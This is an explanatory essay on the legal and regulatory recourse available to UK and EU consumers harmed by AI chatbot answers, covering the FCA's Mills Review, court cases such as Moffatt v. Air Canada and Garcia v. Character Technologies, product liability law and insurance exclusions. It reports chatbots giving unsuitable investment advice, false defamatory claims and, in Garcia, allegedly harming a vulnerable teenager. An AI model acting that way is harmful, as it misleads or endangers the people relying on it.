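Suppose a saver needs her £40,000 in a year for a house deposit. She explains this, asks where to put the money, and is told to move all of it into a particular technology fund. The fund falls 30 per cent, leaving her with £28,000. A savings account paying 3 per cent would have given her £41,200, so the recommendation cost her £13,200.

Her position depends on whether the answer came from an online tool run by an authorised advice firm or from a general-purpose chatbot that used the same words.

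| | Authorised firm's tool | General-purpose chatbot, on the FCA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to recommend only what suits her | Yes | No |
| Consumer Duty | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Free complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service | Yes | No |
| Financial Services Compensation Scheme | Up to £85,000 if the firm has failed | No |
| Claim in court | Breach of the suitability rules, contract or negligence | Contract, negligence or consumer law, with little precedent |

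If the firm is authorised, she complains to it first. If it rejects her complaint or takes longer than eight weeks, she can go to the ombudsman, whose decision binds the firm if she accepts it. The ombudsman could order the firm to pay the £13,200, since a volatile fund is unsuitable for money she needs within a year. The compensation scheme applies only if the firm can't pay.

With the chatbot, she can complain to the developer, but nobody independent has to consider the complaint unless she goes to court, where a lawyer might well cost more than she lost.

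A tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably need authorisation, even if it used the same model as the chatbot. Regulation therefore depends on what a company offers the public, and a company that keeps its product general faces less of it than one that builds a careful pensions tool.

### What the Mills Review found

Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led a review of AI in retail finance for its board. The report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), was published on 6 July 2026. It drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of 5,026 people with a bank or savings account. Of those surveyed, 26 per cent agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36 per cent disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57 per cent agreed.

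The survey also asked what would happen if something went wrong after a person used a general-purpose AI service for financial advice. Only 40 per cent correctly answered that there was no formal route to recourse. The rest either didn't know or believed that protections existed. In eight focus groups in London and Leeds, many participants also assumed that safeguards were in place.

With a sample this large, random error on the 40 per cent is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the survey was online, so it may have missed people who are uneasy with technology. The two results also don't show how many people are in the group most at risk, those who both trust chatbots and misunderstand their protection.

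People do seem to care about protection when asked about it. Some 67 per cent were concerned about having no protection if something went wrong. When the survey asked what would make people more willing to use AI, the most common answer was clear protections, at 32 per cent.

Mills judged that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound". Respondents to the review wanted regulators to explain how existing rules apply to AI, and didn't ask for a new system. Mills thought the rules work well when AI supports human decisions, but expected them to come under more strain as AI agents begin to act for people.

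The regulatory perimeter is an exception, because Mills found that it is already under pressure. General-purpose chatbots, whose providers have fewer duties than authorised firms, can tailor a recommendation to one person's circumstances. Authorised firms reported that they can't easily do the same without giving full regulated advice. A newer permission called targeted support lets them make recommendations to groups of consumers with common characteristics, but this is still less personal than what a chatbot offers anyone who types in their salary and savings.

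The conclusion that the framework is sound needs qualifying. The Consumer Duty may be an excellent rule for banks and still not protect a saver who asks a chatbot outside financial regulation for advice.

The review's first recommendation was therefore that the FCA consider an examination of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter, to be finished within three to six months. Six months from publication is 6 January 2027. The examination would cover how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and whether current law already covers some of the answers. The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend a change to the government or leave things as they are. It can't change the perimeter, because the Treasury defines it.

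Mills also suggested stronger powers for the longer term. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright said in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that Mills was "not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech".

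### The FCA's answer in October

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at a Bloomberg event. The FCA is incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). It still regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, although Rusu acknowledged that the line between regulated and unregulated advice is blurring, as Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports.

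According to EconoTimes, Rusu also asked companies that offer general-purpose chatbots to put "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on answers about money. The FCA set no deadline for this request.

The case for disclaimers is that many people wrongly believe they are protected. In July the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, and EconoTimes reports that 44 per cent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. A disclaimer could correct that belief. It would do less for the saver with the technology fund, because learning that she had no ombudsman wouldn't tell her that the recommendation was bad.

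In *AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA gave the firms it regulates examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision and its work with firms testing AI. The examples introduce no new requirements. Rusu also said that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. If firms read that broadly, a bank whose chatbot misquoted a fee to 1,000 borrowers would have to tell the regulator even though no system had gone down.

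### Whether some answers are already regulated advice

Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that the FCA's reading of the law "deserves serious scrutiny". To test this reading, he asked several widely available models for specific financial advice. He also accepts that there are real legal complications.

A business that carries on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption commits a criminal offence under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. One such activity is advising an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Since 2018, most authorised firms have counted as carrying on this activity only when they make a personal recommendation. The wider definition still applies to unauthorised businesses, including a chatbot developer without authorisation.

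The argument then takes four steps:

1. "Move all of it into this technology fund" concerns a particular investment.
2. It recommends buying, so it goes beyond information.
3. The saver receives it as an investor.
4. The developer runs the chatbot as a business, often for a monthly fee.

The first three steps are hard to dispute for an answer like this one, but they fail for many others. "Consider shares for the long term" names no particular investment, and advice to pay a credit card before rent arrears isn't investment advice, though separate rules cover debt counselling. A developer could therefore fall inside the regulatory perimeter for only a few financial questions.

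The fourth step is more doubtful. The developer is certainly in business, but it can reply that it supplies a general tool and never set out to advise on investments. An American developer might add that British law excludes some advice from overseas firms when the customer approaches them. The law also excludes advice in newspapers and regularly updated information services whose main purpose isn't investment advice. A chatbot's private answer doesn't much resemble a newspaper, but the exclusion shows that Parliament has been willing to exempt publishers whose financial advice is incidental.

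No British court has settled the point. The FCA's reading is reasonable for general answers but strained when a chatbot recommends a named fund to someone who has just described her finances. Mills evidently thought the question open enough to want lawyers on the perimeter review, examining the advice boundary and what counts as acting by way of business.

### The case against extending the perimeter

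The government could extend financial regulation to chatbots even if current law leaves them out. The main argument against doing so is that people would lose answers they find useful, and most have no adviser to ask instead. If developers had to meet the suitability rules, many would probably instruct their models to refuse anything that resembled a recommendation. The man with rent arrears would then miss out on good advice as well as bad.

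Drafting the rules is also difficult, because a definition wide enough to cover every chatbot might cover search engines and discussion forums too. Some models are free to download, and if a saver runs one on her own laptop, the regulator has nobody obvious to authorise.

Evidence of harm is also limited. Tests show that chatbots make mistakes about money, and surveys show that people consult them, but nobody has measured how much British consumers have lost by acting on the answers. This gap is a good reason to do the review quickly but a weaker reason to leave the regulatory perimeter unchanged, because people who cannot complain to an ombudsman leave fewer records of what went wrong.

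The opposing argument is fairness to authorised firms, which bear costs that their unregulated competitors avoid. Greg Davies of the behavioural finance company Oxford Risk argues in International Adviser that "giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot" won't close the advice gap.

The government could regulate only referral arrangements and paid placement, in which a company pays to have its product shown, and leave ordinary explanations of pensions and tax alone. This narrower rule looks easier to defend than full authorisation. Mills expects business models to develop through both arrangements, and a developer that earns money when the saver buys the technology fund has a financial interest in her decision, much as a salesman on commission does.

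### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Where regulation gives no remedy, a harmed customer has to rely on general law. The best-known case, over a modest sum, began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

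Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small disputes, and won in February 2024. He claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue and made negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result.

Air Canada suggested that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it a "remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. In Britain, the Law Commission has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, so a customer can't sue one.

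The airline's second and better argument was that the chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

A bank that told a borrower £30 instead of £300 would be in much the same position. But Moffatt v. Air Canada is narrower than its reputation suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt's conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably wasn't a modern language model, though the airline gave no evidence about how it worked. The tribunal also didn't say how accurate a chatbot has to be. Air Canada lost partly because it offered no evidence that it had taken care.

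### Later cases on false and harmful outputs

Claims against the developers of general-purpose models have been harder to win. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the claim was false and never published it. The judge found that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Walters also had no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's place would have done differently.

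German law has been stricter. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a provisional order against xAI after Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Campact asked the court to stop the statement, and getting such an order is easier than proving a loss.

The leading American case on harmful chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. These included product liability claims, but only for alleged faults in the app's design, not for the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

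Courts have held professionals responsible when they pass on a language model's false output. In a claim against Qatar National Bank that reached the High Court in London in 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited for the claimant didn't exist. The court ruled that lawyers must check what they file, whatever produced it. A financial adviser who pastes a chatbot's pension answer into a client's report can expect similar treatment.

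| Case | Who answered for the output | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, 2024 | The company that put the chatbot on its website | Paid damages |
| Walters, 2025 | Nobody | The developer won |
| Campact, 2025 | The developer | Provisional order to stop the statement |
| Garcia, 2025 to 2026 | The developer and others | Settled before trial |

The saver with the technology fund is closer to Walters than to Moffatt because she used a general-purpose product that carried warnings. Her case is stronger than Walters's in one respect, because she believed the answer and lost money as a result.

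English law would let her claim for a purely financial loss if the developer had assumed responsibility for the accuracy of the chatbot's answer and she had reasonably relied on it. The House of Lords established that principle in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* in 1963. A bank had given a careless credit reference for a company, but it won because it had supplied the reference "without responsibility". The disclaimers that Rusu wants would warn users, but they could also protect developers in the same way. Later legislation limits the use of unfair disclaimers against consumers, so a notice wouldn't always succeed, but the developer of a free chatbot that tells people to check its answers has a fairly strong defence.

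Consumer law offers another route, at least for subscribers, because a business that sells a service must provide it with reasonable care and skill. Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission paper which found that the effectiveness of consumer protection law against AI-related harm depends on the context, and that the law may need reform.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proving negligence. The directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them once the claimant shows they are likely.

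Those provisions sound ideal for someone with a grievance against a language model. But the directive has a closed list of the damage it covers:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally

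Losing money on a bad recommendation isn't on the list, and the directive's recitals name "pure economic loss" as a kind of damage that doesn't trigger liability by itself. Someone who misses a month's work after a defective product injures her can recover her lost wages because they result from the injury, but the saver can't recover her £13,200 under the directive because it didn't result from an injury or damage to property. Most wrong financial advice is outside the directive for the same reason, although national laws on contract and negligence still apply.

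Abuse and dangerous instructions are more promising grounds for a claim. A recognised psychiatric illness caused by a chatbot's messages would qualify as harm, but the claimant would still face another limit, because the recitals also state that information is not a product.

An older case could complicate this. An Austrian newspaper printed a tip about treating pain with grated horseradish and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the tip and injured her foot. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the printed tip. The claimant could reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, while the software produced it, so the fault is in the product. The claimant's argument seems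 better, but courts haven't yet ruled on it under the new directive.

The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI. It could have helped people claim for financial losses where national law allowed it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Britain is outside the new directive and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which also limits product liability to death, injury and damage to property.

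### How insurers treat output failures

For years, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so a company liable for its chatbot's false output could claim successfully if the claim otherwise fitted the policy's wording. Insurers dislike covering a risk they haven't priced, and some have begun to exclude it.

Many US insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is part of the data company Verisk and unrelated to the standards organisation behind ISO/IEC 27001. For 2026, it introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that most American businesses buy. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower version, CG 40 48, excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes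 defamation.

These exclusions matter less for wrong financial advice than headlines suggest, because general liability policies don't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss. That loss falls under professional indemnity insurance (called errors and omissions insurance in the US). Some insurers have written AI exclusions for that insurance too. W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an absolute exclusion for several professional and management policies. It applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

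| What the bank's chatbot does | Policy that would normally respond | Exclusion that would remove the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely tells a shop that a customer is a fraudster | General liability | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |
| Gives a dangerous instruction, and someone is hurt | General liability | CG 40 47 |
| Quotes £30 for a £300 fee | Professional indemnity | One like Berkley's |

Other insurers sell cover for the same failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when AI underperforms, including when it hallucinates. AIUC insures agents certified under its own standard.

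Buyers need to check what triggers a payment. Some of this cover pays only if performance falls below an agreed level. If a chatbot answers 95 per cent of questions correctly when the insurer tests it and later drops to 85 per cent, the fall could trigger a payment. If the insurer had agreed to 85 per cent from the start, a chatbot performing at that level would do as much harm without triggering a payment.

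Small losses raise another difficulty, because the payout can depend on whether the insurer counts them as one claim. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each recover £270 from the bank, whose policy has an excess of £5,000 per claim. If the insurer treats these as separate claims, it pays nothing because none reaches the excess. If it treats them as one claim, it pays £265,000. Policies often combine claims that have a common cause. A single wrong fee document is clearly a common cause, but it is less clear that 1,000 wrong answers have one if the model sampled the wrong token independently each time.

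### Whether liability and insurance can set a standard

Courts often have to decide how careful a business should have been when no rule gives a number. An American judge, Learned Hand, put the idea as a formula in 1947. A business is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P · L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. The earlier calculation of when human review is worth its cost uses the same reasoning.

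If one of the bank's ten wrong fees a day leads a customer to borrow, 365 customers a year would lose £98,550 between them. A table of approved fees that caught 80 per cent of the mistakes would save them £78,840. If the bank could install the table for £20,000 a year and chose not to, it would have difficulty showing that it had taken reasonable care.

This standard varies with the stakes and becomes stricter as precautions get cheaper, so it requires no universal error limit. Quarterly tests and certificates could also influence it, because a claimant can point to what other companies do, which is the kind of evidence Walters lacked.

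A standard of this sort develops through judgments, and output failures produce few of them. Garcia settled, and Moffatt set no binding precedent. Most people who overpay by £270 will never sue, which also weakens the bank's incentive to fix the errors. If only 5 per cent of those 365 customers claim, the bank pays about £4,900 a year, far less than the table of fees would cost, so a bank that considered only its legal bills would leave the errors alone. Customers of authorised firms can complain to the ombudsman for free, which reduces this problem, and the FCA can order a firm to compensate people who never complained. Neither remedy is available against a general-purpose chatbot.

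Insurers can act sooner than courts because they set their conditions before anyone is hurt. They can also reward testing. An insurer that has seen 300 correct answers and no wrong ones can be confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the chatbot answers 100,000 fee questions and one in ten customers given a wrong answer acts on it, the insurer has to allow for losses of up to £27,000. After 3,000 correct answers with no wrong ones, that figure falls to £2,700. If the premium reflects the reduction, the bank has a financial reason to pay for the larger test.

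But an insurer cares about the claims it expects to pay, not the full harm a chatbot causes. It also has little past data for setting premiums, and a new model can make that data obsolete within months. The insurer can simply exclude AI from its coverage, but then it has no financial reason to care how accurate the chatbot is.

Liability and insurance are therefore most useful for a mistake like Air Canada's, where a company's own chatbot misstates a fact that anyone can check and a customer can prove what the mistake cost. They are least useful for unsuitable advice from a general-purpose chatbot, because the loss is purely financial, the provider has disclaimed responsibility, and the amount lost may not justify the time spent arguing over whether the advice was wrong. A rule made in advance would work better for such advice than occasional lawsuits.
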